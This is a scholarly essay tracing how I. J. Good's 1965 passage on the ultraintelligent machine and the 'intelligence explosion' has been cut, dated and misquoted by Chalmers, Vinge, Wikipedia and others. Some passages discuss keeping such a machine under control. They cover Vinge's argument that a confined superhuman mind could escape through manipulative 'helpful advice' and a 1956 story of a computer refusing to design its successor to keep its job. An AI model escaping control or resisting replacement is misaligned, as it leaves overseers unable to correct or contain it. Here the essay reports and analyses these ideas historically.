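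However, Chicago also has a more general rule that an omission must not misrepresent the sense of the original. A serious misrepresentation remains one with or without an ellipsis. Turning "if *D*, then *N*" into "*N*" changes the sense, so the cut is doubtful under Chicago even though the punctuation is correct.

When Chalmers was writing, the sixth edition of the American Psychological Association's *Publication Manual* (2009) told writers not to end a quotation with an ellipsis unless they needed one to prevent misinterpretation. That exception clearly applies to Good's sentence. The seventh edition (2019) dropped the exception and allows an ellipsis at the end only if the source has one there.

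The *MLA Handbook*, which is common in literary studies, is the strictest of the three. It requires an ellipsis whenever the quoted words look like a complete sentence but the original sentence was longer. The writer can omit the ellipsis if the quotation is obviously a fragment, because readers can see that something is missing. "Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" looks like a complete sentence, so under the MLA rule both writers should have marked the cut. Neither had to follow that handbook, but its rule would have helped their readers most.

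Awret's *Introduction* quotes Good with the same cut and the same full stop as Chalmers's article. Awret very probably took the quotation from Chalmers, because his next sentence, on who introduced the term "singularity", matches one of Chalmers's word for word. The cut also appears in University of Notre Dame lecture slides that follow Chalmers. The slides print "surpass" with a hyphen in the middle, left over from a line break in his article.

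MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* is a more surprising case, because MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute) wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The FAQ ends the quotation at "need ever make", with a full stop and no ellipsis. It puts "intelligence explosion" in single quotation marks with the comma outside them, as Chalmers's article does, while Good and Kurzweil both use double marks with the comma inside. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the FAQ's text came from Chalmers or from someone who had copied him. If so, whoever wrote the FAQ may never have known that Good's sentence went on to say that people would have to keep the machine under control.

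## Vernor Vinge's quotation, which joins two distant sentences

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, kept the docility clause that Chalmers and Kurzweil cut. He quotes Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The essay predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Good appears in a brief history of this idea, just after von Neumann.

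Vinge's quotation starts at the definition of the machine and runs to the end of the docility clause. Three dots follow, and then the concluding forecast from page 78 of the paper. There Good calls it "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" and that it "will be the last invention that man need make". Vinge's quotation ends there with a full stop.

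### Forty-five pages in three dots

The ellipsis in Vinge's quotation replaces forty-five pages, which contain Good's estimate of the machine's value and almost all of his theory of the brain. Most readers would guess that it replaces a few sentences, or perhaps a paragraph. Vinge's reference doesn't help them, because it gives only the page range of the whole paper, 31–88.

The gap also looks larger in some copies than in others. In the copy that the news site The Decoder republished, the dots have a line to themselves and the forecast starts a new paragraph. In another copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the dots and the forecast follow "under control" on the same line, so Good seems to go almost straight from the condition to the date. Both copies contain the slip "any any man" in the definition. *Technological Singularity*, a shorter, edited version, corrects the slip but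 also runs the two passages together. The slip could help trace later quotations, since anyone who repeats it probably took Good's words from Vinge.

Vinge's join is honest by the usual conventions. He keeps the passages in Good's order, marks the omission between them, and chooses two on the same subject. He could have avoided any misunderstanding by ending the first quotation and introducing the second with a phrase such as "Good concludes that".

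### What Vinge cuts from the forecast

Good's sentence continues after "need make" with "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'", and the next sentence is "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." Vinge omits both without marking the cut.

Vinge therefore cuts Good off just after a "last invention" claim, as Chalmers did, but distorts him much less. Chalmers removed a condition, whereas Vinge removed a reason, and a claim quoted without its reason is still one that Good made. Vinge's readers have also just seen that reason in the quoted paragraph.

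The missing sentence about society is a greater loss because it comes close to Vinge's own thesis. He calls the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded", and he says science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". The missing sentence, which is eight words long, would have shown that Good also thought people couldn't picture what would follow.

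### Good leaves out his own condition

Vinge's quotation puts Good's two "last invention" sentences close enough together to compare:

| | Page 33 | Page 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "the last invention that man need ever make" | "the last invention that man need make" |
| Condition | The machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it | None |
| Confidence | No hedge | "More probable than not" |
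| Date | None | Within the twentieth century |
| Reason | The intelligence explosion, in the sentence before | The intelligence explosion, in the same sentence |

Good himself drops the docility clause when he repeats the earlier sentence almost exactly in his paper's Conclusions. He may have meant the second version as shorthand for the first, since authors often leave out some qualifications when they restate their claims in a conclusion. If he had decided that docility no longer mattered, he would probably have said why.

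Alternatively, Good may have left out the condition because he expected it to be met, as forecasters often do. "More probable than not" seems to cover both halves of the sentence, the building of the machine and its being the last invention. Let *b* be the probability that someone builds the machine by the end of the century, and *d* the probability that it is docile if they do. If only a docile machine would be the last invention people need, Good is saying that *b* × *d* is more than 50%, so each must be more than 50%. With *b* at 70%, for example, *d* would have to be above 71%. On this reading, Good is making a fairly optimistic forecast about control, and he gives no argument for it.

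On the boldest reading, the machine will be the last invention people need whether it is docile or not. That would make the condition in the first sentence pointless. The word "since" gives the reading some support, because Good offers the explosion alone as his reason, and on his account an undocile machine could set one off too. But Good also gives the explosion as his reason in the first sentence, with the word "thus", and he still thought a condition was needed there.

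The most likely explanation is that Good was using shorthand. He had no need to repeat a sixteen-word proviso in a summary, and he may not have noticed that the sentence implied anything about the chance of docility. By putting the forecast immediately after the condition, Vinge's quotation makes the optimistic reading more tempting than it is in the paper. Good seems to have just considered whether the machine would be docile and concluded that it probably would be.

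Chalmers and Kurzweil could say in their defence that Good had dropped the clause before they did. This makes their cut less serious, because the claim they attribute to him is close to one he printed. But when Good dropped the condition, on page 78, he called the claim only "more probable than not". His sentence on page 33 has the condition and no such hedge. The shortened quotation has neither, so it is stronger than both of Good's sentences. A writer who wants his unconditional version can quote page 78, but should include the hedge.

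### The argument with and without a date

In the quoted paragraph, Good argues that an explosion would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, but he gives no date. By adding Good's forecast of when someone will build one, Vinge turns the argument into a prediction that readers could check by the end of 2000, less than eight years after the symposium.

This suits an essay that makes its own dated prediction, but the two predictions don't agree. Vinge says he will be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrives before 2005 or after 2030. Good thought it would probably arrive by the end of 2000, so Vinge is quoting a forecast he expects to fail, though he doesn't point this out. He does mention Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Good's claim, then twenty-eight years old, is a clear example.

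Without the forecast, the argument looks timeless. Barrat quotes the paragraph without the forecast and introduces it as a "simple and elegant proof". Chalmers introduces it as "the basic argument" for an explosion, a description that would suit it in any decade. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* says the concept anticipates "the eventual existence of superhuman intelligence". "Eventual" fits the paragraph, but Good expected the machine within about thirty-five years.

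Leaving out the date is fair to Good's argument. No ultraintelligent machine appeared in the twentieth century, so the failed forecast is not evidence against his reasoning that one would cause an intelligence explosion. But the omission makes Good look like a better forecaster than he was. Readers deciding how much weight to give his word "unquestionably" might want to know that he had been too confident about the date.

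CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, about a proposed Cambridge centre for the study of extinction-level risks, says Good wrote that such a machine would be built "in the near future". This omits his hedge and his deadline, making the forecast more confident than his but harder to check, because "near" has no agreed limit. The article also wrongly says he wrote the paper for *New Scientist*, and it says the machine will be the last invention that mankind "will ever make", where Good wrote "need ever make".

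Quoting the forecast alone makes Good look like someone who simply got a date wrong. The entry for him on the website Boys Who Cried AI gives 1965 as the year of the prediction, 2000 as the "predicted arrival" and "closed" as the status. Its quotation stops at "will be built", with a full stop in place of the rest of the sentence. The entry calls this the foundational statement of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the quoted words don't mention an explosion, which Good brings up later in the sentence.

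The entry is right that the machine didn't arrive, but it is less accurate about what Good predicted. The year 2000 was the end of the period he allowed, not his best guess. If he thought the machine was more likely than not to arrive by then, he must have put even odds on an earlier date, and Good (1962) had suggested 1978.

Good also gave a probability, so a single miss doesn't prove that he was unreasonable. Suppose he put the chance at 60% and a sceptic put it at 10%. The machine's failure to appear then had a probability of 40% on Good's view and 90% on the sceptic's, so it favours the sceptic by 9 to 4. That should lower a reader's confidence in Good's judgement about timing, though not by as much as the word "closed" suggests.

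### Vinge's complaint about Good

Immediately after the quotation, Vinge says that Good captured "the essence of the runaway" but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge adds that such a machine would no more be people's "tool" than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

The 1965 paper does *mention* disturbing consequences. The docility clause implies that people might lose control of the machine, and the valuation on the next page allows for a negative value, a redundant human race and new social problems. At the end Good says the explosion will transform society in an "unimaginable" way, a word that is at least as worrying as it is hopeful.

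But Good doesn't pursue any of this very far. He never says what a machine that was not docile would do, or whether a redundant human race would survive. His remarks on the machine's social effects take up a small part of a four-page section, and then he moves on to engineering. Vinge goes much further. He considers human extinction, then asks whether something might be worse, such as a world in which superhuman minds use minds like ours as components, some only to process signals. If "pursue" means working out what a possibility would be like, Vinge is right about the 1965 paper.

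Good could reply that nobody can describe the unimaginable. He had already declined in his introduction to guess the principles behind the later machines. Vinge has the same difficulty, and admits that he has "only analogies" for what happens after the Singularity. Still, Good could have said more about the first machine, which humans would build. He could also imagine the worst, since in 1959 he had mentioned the extermination of the human race.

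Vinge's remark about tools is less fair. People don't normally call tools docile, so Good's condition that the machine be docile suggests that he was thinking of something with a will of its own. His story of the unwilling machine and his question about whether machines could feel pain suggest the same. Good hoped that people could control such a machine, and Vinge thought they couldn't, but Good didn't regard it as just a tool.

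Readers of Vinge's essay can't easily judge the complaint for themselves because, apart from the docility clause, his quotation omits almost all the evidence against it. That evidence is either on page 34, which the ellipsis skips, or in the sentence that follows the quoted text in Good's paper.

Vinge returns to Good when he discusses Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines by rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge describes this proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution", a remark that the edited version of the essay leaves out. Good had already included some caution in the clause that Vinge quotes. But Drexler was more cautious, because he wanted people to design the safeguards, whereas Good's clause relies on the machine to explain them.

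Vinge rejects confinement altogether. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In ten years, the masters would do about as much thinking as the prisoner does in five minutes. Vinge has little doubt that within years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. He aims this argument at Drexler, but it applies even more directly to Good, whose plan depends on taking the machine's advice about how to control it.

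## Leaving out the references and the remarks on science fiction

Vinge wrote science fiction himself, yet the first words he replaced with an ellipsis were Good's two sentences about it. Most other writers end their quotation before those sentences. Most also delete the bracketed references from the middle of the paragraph, usually without marking the cut. Without the references and the remarks on science fiction, readers can easily think that Good was announcing a completely new idea.

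### References 22, 34 and 44

All three works cited in the 1965 bracket are Good's own, although its opening words, "see for example", would lead a reader to expect a sample of what several people had written. They are his 1951 review, his 1959 lecture and his 1962 essay. The 1962 essay had already cited the other two together, in a note to the phrase "explosive development in science".

Reference 22, Good (1951), is the review, published in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, and it recommends a book of lectures on computing by the physicist D. R. Hartree. Near the end, Good takes up Hartree's question of whether machines will ever think for themselves. He says that if future machines can, then machines designed before 1948 presumably can too, given a suitable programme and some random numbers in the store. He imagines a nearly human or perhaps superhuman machine becoming "a modern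 oracle". He thinks a machine would probably overtake man intellectually once it "could do its own programming". Then he drops the subject because such speculations would not suit the matter-of-fact style of Hartree's book.

The review doesn't mention an explosion or anything else that might happen after the machine overtakes people. It does contain an idea similar to the design premise, since Good already thinks that the decisive skill is one people use to make machines work. In 1951 he has the machine overtake people by learning to program itself, whereas in 1965 he defines it as surpassing everyone and concludes from this that it can design machines.

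Reference 34 is the lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed in June 1959. In it he states the explosion outright and gives a reason, missing from the quoted paragraph, for expecting the change to be fast. Good thinks that a mechanical brain will probably not be really useful until it is near a "critical size". If so, there will be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thinks it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

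Reference 44, the 1962 essay, describes a route to the machine. Good says the main problem is to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, but a small percentage on top of that would pay for "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

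The essay also contains doubts that Good leaves out of the quoted paragraph. He considers that machines might have a ceiling that keeps them below gifted people, and calls it only "odds on" that they don't. In a note he wonders whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would be impossible to organise and might become "mentally unbalanced". An editor's comment adds that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

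The possible ceiling doesn't contradict the word "unquestionably" in the 1965 paragraph, because a machine stuck below gifted people would not be ultraintelligent and Good's claim would not apply to it. The problem of organisation is more awkward for him, because it might appear just after a machine had overtaken people, and then a bigger successor would be no better. Facts such as the link between genius and madness suggested this problem to Good, though he thinks they have more acceptable explanations. Still, a reader who followed the bracketed reference would find a fuller case for the explosion than the paragraph gives, and a reason to doubt it.

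### Credit for a new idea

Without the bracket, Good seems to be announcing a discovery, because he defines a term, puts "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks and argues from his definition, though he doesn't say in the paragraph that the idea is new. Scientific American says that he "first pointed out" in 1965 what might happen when machines start to boost their own intelligence. History of Information says that the 1965 paper originated the concept. In Bookmate's extract, Bostrom more carefully says that Good "might have been the first", but he quotes only the 1965 passage.

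Even if Good was the first to make the point, 1965 is at least six years too late, because IBM had printed his lecture in 1959. His remarks on science fiction cast further doubt on whether he was the first, since they imply that storytellers had already made the point. He also says it is "seldom" rather than "never" made outside science fiction, so a few other people may have made it there too. He cites only himself, perhaps because he knew of hardly anyone else.

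Keeping the bracketed reference numbers doesn't help much if readers can't see the list they refer to. flyingpenguin prints all three numbers without the works they stand for, so a reader could reasonably guess that three other scientists had said it before and give Good too little credit instead of too much. Someone who drops the numbers to make the quotation easier to read can avoid both mistakes by mentioning that Good himself had made the claim before.

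### What "this point" means

Good finds it curious that "this point" comes up so seldom outside science fiction. He has just written the docility clause, so he could mean the need to control the machine. The paragraph would then end with a warning that scientists are ignoring a danger that novelists can see. If he means the explosion, he is complaining that scientists have overlooked an enormous change, and the docility clause is a passing qualification. He could also mean the whole previous sentence, that the machine will be the last invention people need to make if they can control it. In that case he thinks people have neglected both the machine's promise and the need to control it.

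Grammar slightly favours reading "this" as a reference to the whole sentence before it. "This" usually refers to what came just before, and the main statement there is the "last invention" claim, which the docility clause only limits.

The lines that follow favour reading "this point" as the intelligence explosion. Good next discusses the story of the unwilling machine and then Bowden's remark, from which he concludes that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. This repeats the complaint in "so seldom" and names what people are missing. Good does not mention keeping a machine under control between the two complaints.

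The complaint would also have been less accurate if it had been about control, because Turing, Good's wartime colleague, had said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Good may not have known of the remark.

So "this point" is most likely the explosion and its consequences for human inventors. Control may be part of it, since Good had made it a condition of the "last invention" claim, but he doesn't single it out. Readers who have only the paragraph can't see most of this evidence and may well take "this point" to mean control. flyingpenguin responds to the remark on science fiction by citing *Frankenstein*, in which a man loses control of the creature he has made, and then immediately criticises the docility clause.

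### The machine that wanted to keep its job

Good's example is a machine worried about losing its job, but a reader who stops at "take science fiction seriously" will probably imagine that he was thinking of killer robots.

Good doesn't name the story, but Ptak (2011), on a science bookshop's blog, describes one that fits. It is "Day of Reckoning" by Jackson W. Granholm, published in the magazine *Computers and Automation* in July 1956. The staff of a computer called SUPERVAC tell it to "Describe the detailed design of your superior successor!" About twelve hours later, it replies that it has an "EXCELLENT POSITION HERE" and doesn't wish to give it up.

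Good published an article in the same magazine in 1959, so he may well have read Granholm's story. This is only a guess, because another writer could easily have had the same idea for a joke. Good had also raised the difficulty in 1962, without mentioning fiction, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself and that people could let it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". He may have forgotten where he got the idea, or he may have thought of it himself and come across the story later.

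If Granholm was the source, the line between science fiction and technical writing is less clear than Good's phrase "outside of science fiction" suggests. People in the field read *Computers and Automation* for technical news, and Granholm drew on his own work with a large computer at Boeing. Computer professionals had therefore seen the idea of a machine designing its successor, even if only as a joke.

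The story is also about control, since a machine that refuses an order is not docile, but Good doesn't treat it that way. His remedy leaves the machine in its job and makes it more capable, but not more obedient. A machine that won't design its successor because it wants to keep its position might refuse, for the same reason, to tell people how to control it, and the docility clause would then fail. Good wrote that clause only a few lines earlier and doesn't make the connection, which again suggests that he was thinking mainly about the intelligence explosion.

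### Good's tone

Good returns to science fiction on the next page, just after predicting that people will fear, respect and perhaps love the machines. In a passage that Barrat quotes, he admits that the prediction "might appear fanciful to some readers", but he thinks it "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Because he is clearly talking here about how the machines will affect people, this passage is better evidence than the remark about "this point" that Good thought scientists were neglecting the social consequences.

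Good expected some readers to find him ridiculous, and he was willing to risk it. In 1951 he dropped the subject of superhuman machines because it didn't suit a sober book, and in 1965 he complained that hardly anyone raised it except in stories. He was serious about the subject but often joked about it. In the IBM lecture, shortly before he mentions the extermination of the human race, he says he is "rather shaken by the idea of a large steel lobster" wandering about the local county. In 1962 he says that the machines will need "impressive status-acquiring boxes" to be effective advisers, and he ends his plan for world government with "Oracles of the world unite!"

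The usual excerpt keeps none of this. It gives a definition and a deduction that includes the word "unquestionably", and Barrat calls it a proof. The two sentences on science fiction make the passage sound more like speculation, as Good's title describes it. They are also awkward for anyone trying to persuade sceptics that the danger is more than science fiction. That would be a motive for leaving them out, but nothing shows that any of these writers did so for that reason.

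Connolly and colleagues describe the threatening scenarios that follow their quotation as "once the exclusive domain of science fiction". Good's next sentence, which they leave out, would have supported their point, because in it a scientist complains in 1965 that people have left a closely related subject to fiction. But "exclusive" is too strong, since Good's paper and his 1959 lecture both mention dangers from such machines.

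### Wikipedia's longer quotation

Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* keeps both sentences on science fiction. They were in a copy from May 2023 and are still there in October 2026. The article omits the bracketed references without marking the cut.

The current article introduces the quotation by saying that Good originated the concept in 1965 and that he said people underappreciated the risks. The first claim doesn't fit the quotation very well, because in it Good says that the point does come up in science fiction. The second assumes that "this point" is the problem of control, which is natural in an article about existential risk, particularly as the quotation ends before the story and Bowden. But if Good meant the explosion, the editors have presented a complaint about scientists' lack of imagination as one about their lack of caution. They could have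 said that Good thought the subject seldom came up outside science fiction, and left readers to decide which subject he meant.

After the quotation, the article says that Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky occasionally worried that a superintelligence could seize control, but issued no call to action. Wikipedia called these worries "philosophical" in 2023, but its editors have since removed the word. The claim that they issued no call to action is fair if it means a call to guard against the machines, though the opening sentence of Good's paper amounts to a call to build one.

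## The dates given for the paper

Wikipedia and most people who quote Good's paper date it to 1965. The publisher's website gives 1966, a blog post has 1964 in its title, and a set of lecture slides gives 1957. Both 1965 and 1966 are defensible. The blogger used the year Good finished writing the paper, and 1957 is wrong.

### When Good wrote it

In a footnote on page 31, Good says that he based the paper on two talks. He gave the first in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He completed the first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended" version in May 1964.

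Other details in the paper fit these dates. Good twice uses "recent" when mentioning the IEEE meetings, which was natural in April 1963 but would have been odd in 1965. One instance is in his reply to Bowden, just after the quoted paragraph. He must have written the reply, as printed, after the January meetings, so it can't have been part of the Los Angeles talk. The IEEE was formed only on 1 January 1963, when two older engineering societies merged.

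Good also thanks Mrs Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for the typing. IDA was the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was a consultant there from 1962 to 1964, then held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory until 1967. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews's history of mathematics site, gives the same dates for IDA and Trinity, so the two English affiliations on the title page can't date from the first draft. Good published the paper while he held the English posts, as History of Information says, but he apparently wrote most of it in America.

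| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | Bowden makes his remark on British television |
| October 1962 | Good speaks in Los Angeles |
| January 1963 | Good speaks at the IEEE meetings |
| April 1963 | Good completes the first draft |
| May 1964 | Good completes the amended version |
| 1964 | Good takes up his posts at Trinity College and the Atlas Laboratory |
| 1965 | Copyright date of *Advances in Computers*, volume 6 |
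| 1966 | Year given for the volume on the publisher's website |
| July 1967 | Good moves to Virginia |
| March 2005 | Virginia Tech issues a three-page reprint |

### 1965 or 1966

The case for 1965 rests on the book's copyright date. Virginia Tech's record of its reprint of Good's paper gives the source as volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, "©1965". Bibliographers have generally used that date. dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, dates the whole volume to 1965 and lists Good's paper in it. BibBase, which supplies ready-made references, also dates the paper to 1965 and lists Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff as the editors and Academic Press as the publisher.

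The 1966 date comes from ScienceDirect, where Elsevier now sells the series. Its page for the paper reads "Volume 6, 1966, Pages 31-88". The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, keeps a copy of that page in its entry for the paper, which has 1965 in the heading and 1966 in the year field. Pablo Stafforini's bibliography lists the paper under 1966 with an abstract that matches the publisher's summary on ScienceDirect, so he probably took both from there. The writer Gwern Branwen's website also files its scan of the paper under 1966.

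There are two likely explanations for the extra year. The printed volume may have reached libraries in early 1966, in which case ScienceDirect has the true publication date and the date on the copyright page is slightly early. Or someone may have entered the wrong year when Elsevier put its old volumes online. The paper's digital identifier has "08" where publishers put the year of assignment, so the online record probably dates from 2008, more than forty years after publication. That makes it weaker evidence than a date printed in the book.

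A citation should use 1965 because it is the date in the volume, most readers will search for it, and nothing shows that it is wrong. But someone who gives 1966 has hardly been careless, since reference software fills in that year when the paper is downloaded from its publisher. If the date of Good's thinking matters to the argument, a writer can add that he wrote the paper in 1963 and 1964.

### 1964, the year Good finished

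The title of the flyingpenguin post begins "Good 1964", like an academic citation giving the year of publication. The post quotes Good's note about the drafts in full, so readers can see where 1964 came from, but someone who copies only the title will date the paper's publication a year too early.

The year given in the post is a good date for the text, though it needed the word "written" before it. Good finished the amended version eight to nineteen months before publication, depending on when in 1965 the volume appeared, and his argument belongs to the earlier date. April 1963 would be an even better date for most of the paper, because he says he changed the draft only slightly after that.

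### "LJ Good" in 1957

The plainly wrong date is 1957, which appears in slides for a philosophy lecture at the University of Notre Dame in 2018–19. The lecturer says that "a 1957 article by LJ Good" set out the argument for a singularity, then quotes the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the claim about an intelligence explosion and the "last invention" claim. The reading for the lecture was Chalmers's article, which ends its quotation of Good at the same point.

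Good's paper can't date from 1957. It mentions a 1962 television broadcast and meetings of a society that didn't exist until 1963, and the note on its first page gives the dates of both drafts. The lecturer must have chosen the year without seeing that page or without reading it carefully. The mistake didn't come from Chalmers, who names I. J. Good and gives 1965.

"LJ" is fairly easy to explain. In many typefaces a capital I looks the same as a small l, and someone who took it for an l might have "corrected" it to a capital L. That kind of mistake wouldn't turn 1965 into 1957. The lecturer may have misremembered the year, or taken it from notes that were already wrong. The slides also put AlphaZero's hundred-game match against the chess program Stockfish in 2015, but DeepMind announced that result in December 2017. This second error makes a lapse of memory a little more likely, as the lecturer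 evidently didn't check every date.

The quotation itself almost certainly came from Chalmers. Its stray hyphen in "surpass" matches a line break in his article. The ending also matches his, but this is much weaker evidence because Yudkowsky and Kurzweil stop at the same words.

Good's own methods show how the two clues add up. His first book developed Turing's idea of measuring evidence in decibans, a unit that IEEE Computer Society describes as the smallest weight of evidence that intuition can perceive. If *H* is the hypothesis that the lecturer copied Chalmers and *E* is a clue, its weight in decibans is

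10 log₁₀ [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)].

Suppose that half of the other available copies also end at "need ever make". The ending is then twice as likely if the lecturer used Chalmers, which is worth about 3 decibans. Suppose also that a quotation pasted from Chalmers would keep the hyphen half the time, while only one in fifty of the other copies would have a hyphen there. The hyphen is then twenty-five times as likely if the lecturer used Chalmers, which is worth about 14 decibans. Together the two clues are worth 17 decibans, a factor of fifty, and would raise an even chance to about 98%. These inputs are guesses, but under any reasonable guesses the hyphen would still be much stronger evidence than the ending. The lecturer also quotes two other passages from Chalmers and borrows his terms "AI+" and "AI++", which makes it even more likely that the quotation came from Chalmers.

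The lecturer may have read Good's paper, since people who know a text well still paste from whichever copy is open. The lecturer also may not have chosen to leave out the docility clause, which was already missing from the reading. The wrong date would be more useful than the cut for tracing later copies. Two writers could easily end the quotation at the same place independently, but if a second document attributed the passage to "L. J. Good" in 1957, one of the two would almost certainly derive from the other, or both from a common source.

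The slide gives the wrong year and the wrong initial and doesn't name the article, so students' best chance of finding the original was to search for the quoted words or go through Chalmers's references.

### Good's other works with similar titles and dates

The titles of Good's 1965 paper and his IBM lecture, Good (1959), both begin with "Speculations", and his 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. A writer who remembers only "Good's speculations about machines" could give the quoted paragraph any of the three dates.

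A date of 1959 can be correct for a quotation about an explosion of machine intelligence, however. Stafforini correctly gives that year on a separate page that quotes the "explosion" passage from Good's lecture. The year is wrong only when it is given for the definition of the ultraintelligent machine, which comes from the later paper.

Readers can find the wrong work even when they have the correct year. In 1965 Good also published a book, *The Estimation of Probabilities*, and a *New Scientist* article, *Logic of Man and Machine*, and *The Scientist Speculates* came out in paperback. Toon describes the article as a reply to the common view that no machine could ever be as intelligent as a person. Good argued that human intelligence has limits and that people could eventually build a machine to match or exceed it.

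Toon keeps this article separate from the paper in *Advances in Computers*. The CSER article that says Good wrote the paper for *New Scientist* has probably confused the two, which is easy to do because both date from the same year and cover closely related subjects. The mistake doesn't affect the date, but it would lead readers to imagine a short piece for the general public. Good's paper was a long one for computer specialists, with more than a hundred references. Anyone who went to *New Scientist* to check the quotation would also find the wrong text.

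### Putting Good in Virginia too early

Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* attributes the 1965 prediction to a statistician at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now usually called Virginia Tech, but Good didn't work there until two years later. He remembered the date he arrived because of its sevens. In *I. J. (Jack) Good*, a post by Virginia Tech's archivists, he recalls arriving in the seventh hour of 7 July 1967 and getting apartment seven of block seven, "all by chance".

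The label is reasonable as a general description of Good, who spent about three years at Oxford and the rest of his life, more than forty years, in Virginia. Many readers also first learn about him in that setting, as in Barrat's extract in Gizmodo, which tells his story from Blacksburg, where the university is. But when the label appears beside a prediction dated 1965, readers will naturally take it to mean the job he had when he made the prediction.

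Catalogue data from Virginia Tech's repository can lead to the same mistake. The record for Good's paper lists the university as the publisher, Statistics as the author's department and 5 March 2005 as the date of issue. These details are correct for the reprint, Technical Report 05-3, but software that collected them and ignored the note about volume 6 would date the paper to 2005, forty years late, and wrongly place its origin in Virginia.

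The error obscures where Good was in his career when he wrote the paper. He drafted it while advising an American defence institute, before he became a professor at an American university. He had already spent eleven years at Government Communications Headquarters, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. Those jobs are a better starting point than the professorship for understanding why he began with human survival.

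### What a wrong date changes

Dates matter most in arguments about who had an idea first. Stanislaw Ulam published John von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity in 1958, and the slides' date would put Good's paper in print before that. It would also put the paper before Good's own 1958 IBM lecture, which would then look like a rougher repetition of his clearest statement. In fact the lecture came first, and Good spent several years working towards the famous paragraph.

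Dating the paper to 1966 instead of 1965 matters less, but it can make Good, Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann look as if they all reached the idea at once. Minsky wrote about programs that improve themselves in a 1966 article, and von Neumann's work on automata that build more complex automata appeared in a book the same year. But von Neumann had died in 1957, and his editor, Arthur Burks, completed the book. Good had finished his paper by May 1964. A shared publication year would be very weak evidence of when any of them had the idea.

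Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* is another possible source of confusion. The Virginia Tech archivists show a photograph of Good at the film company in 1966, when he was advising Kubrick. Someone who dates the paper to that year might think the film inspired it, but Good had completed the paper about two years earlier.

The date of writing matters much more than the date of publication for understanding the opening sentence. A reader who has only the year 1965 might connect "survival" with Vietnam, where the first American combat troops landed that March, but Good had finished the text ten months before the landing. A student who believed the Notre Dame slides would think instead of 1957, the year of Sputnik, and would have to rule out the Cuban missile crisis as an influence.

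The crisis lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962, the month of Good's Los Angeles talk. His post at IDA also began in 1962, so he may well have been living in America at the time. But nothing in the opening sentence shows when he wrote it. If he wrote it for the talk before the crisis became public on 22 October, the crisis can't have prompted it. If he added it for the first draft, he was writing within six months of the crisis, and the influence Barrat suspects is quite plausible. He could also have added it in the slight amendments of 1963–64.

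The last possibility is the least likely, since the paper's second paragraph, on how to design the machine, follows naturally from the first. If the sentence was in the April draft, Good kept it through a year in which the danger seemed to ease. America and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August. In May 1964 he still wrote that survival depended on building the machine early. Keeping the sentence fits a general worry about mankind's future at least as well as a reaction to one crisis.

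The date of writing also affects how far ahead Good was looking in his concluding forecast. Boys Who Cried AI counts thirty-five years, from 1965 to 2000. If Good made the forecast in his first draft, he was allowing nearly thirty-eight years, from April 1963 to the end of 2000. The prediction was wrong either way, but anyone comparing how far ahead forecasters looked should count from the day they made their forecasts.

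## How Good worded the claim before and after 1965

Good wrote about machines cleverer than people for almost half a century, from his 1951 review to a biographical note of 1998. In most of these texts he said a good outcome depended on what the machines wanted, but he worded the condition differently each time. The other versions help explain what he meant in 1965, and they show how long he kept hoping that people could meet it.

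### From an aim to a motive

In the 1959 lecture, the machine that sets off the explosion only has to be "good enough" to design a better one, without having to surpass anyone. Good suggests a price of $100,000,000 for it. Stafforini and Muehlhauser both replace the price with an ellipsis when they quote Good on the explosion. This is a fair cut, because the argument doesn't depend on the figure.

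Good then says that people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to the machines and that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". This is an early, broader version of the "last invention" claim, covering every kind of work. It also supports reading the 1965 phrase "need ever make" plainly, as a claim about what people will have to do.

Good says that whether the result is utopia or extermination depends on how the machines handle the problem. People can influence this only through the aim they give the machines, which is why he calls that "the important thing". An earlier passage in the lecture suggests why he thought an aim might be enough. He says that an organisation learns if it has an aim and a procedure for achieving it, and improves the procedure in the light of experience. In what he calls learning of type II, it also improves its method of improving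 the procedure, and so on. The aim stays the same at every level, so a machine that started with the aim of serving people would keep that aim however much it learned.

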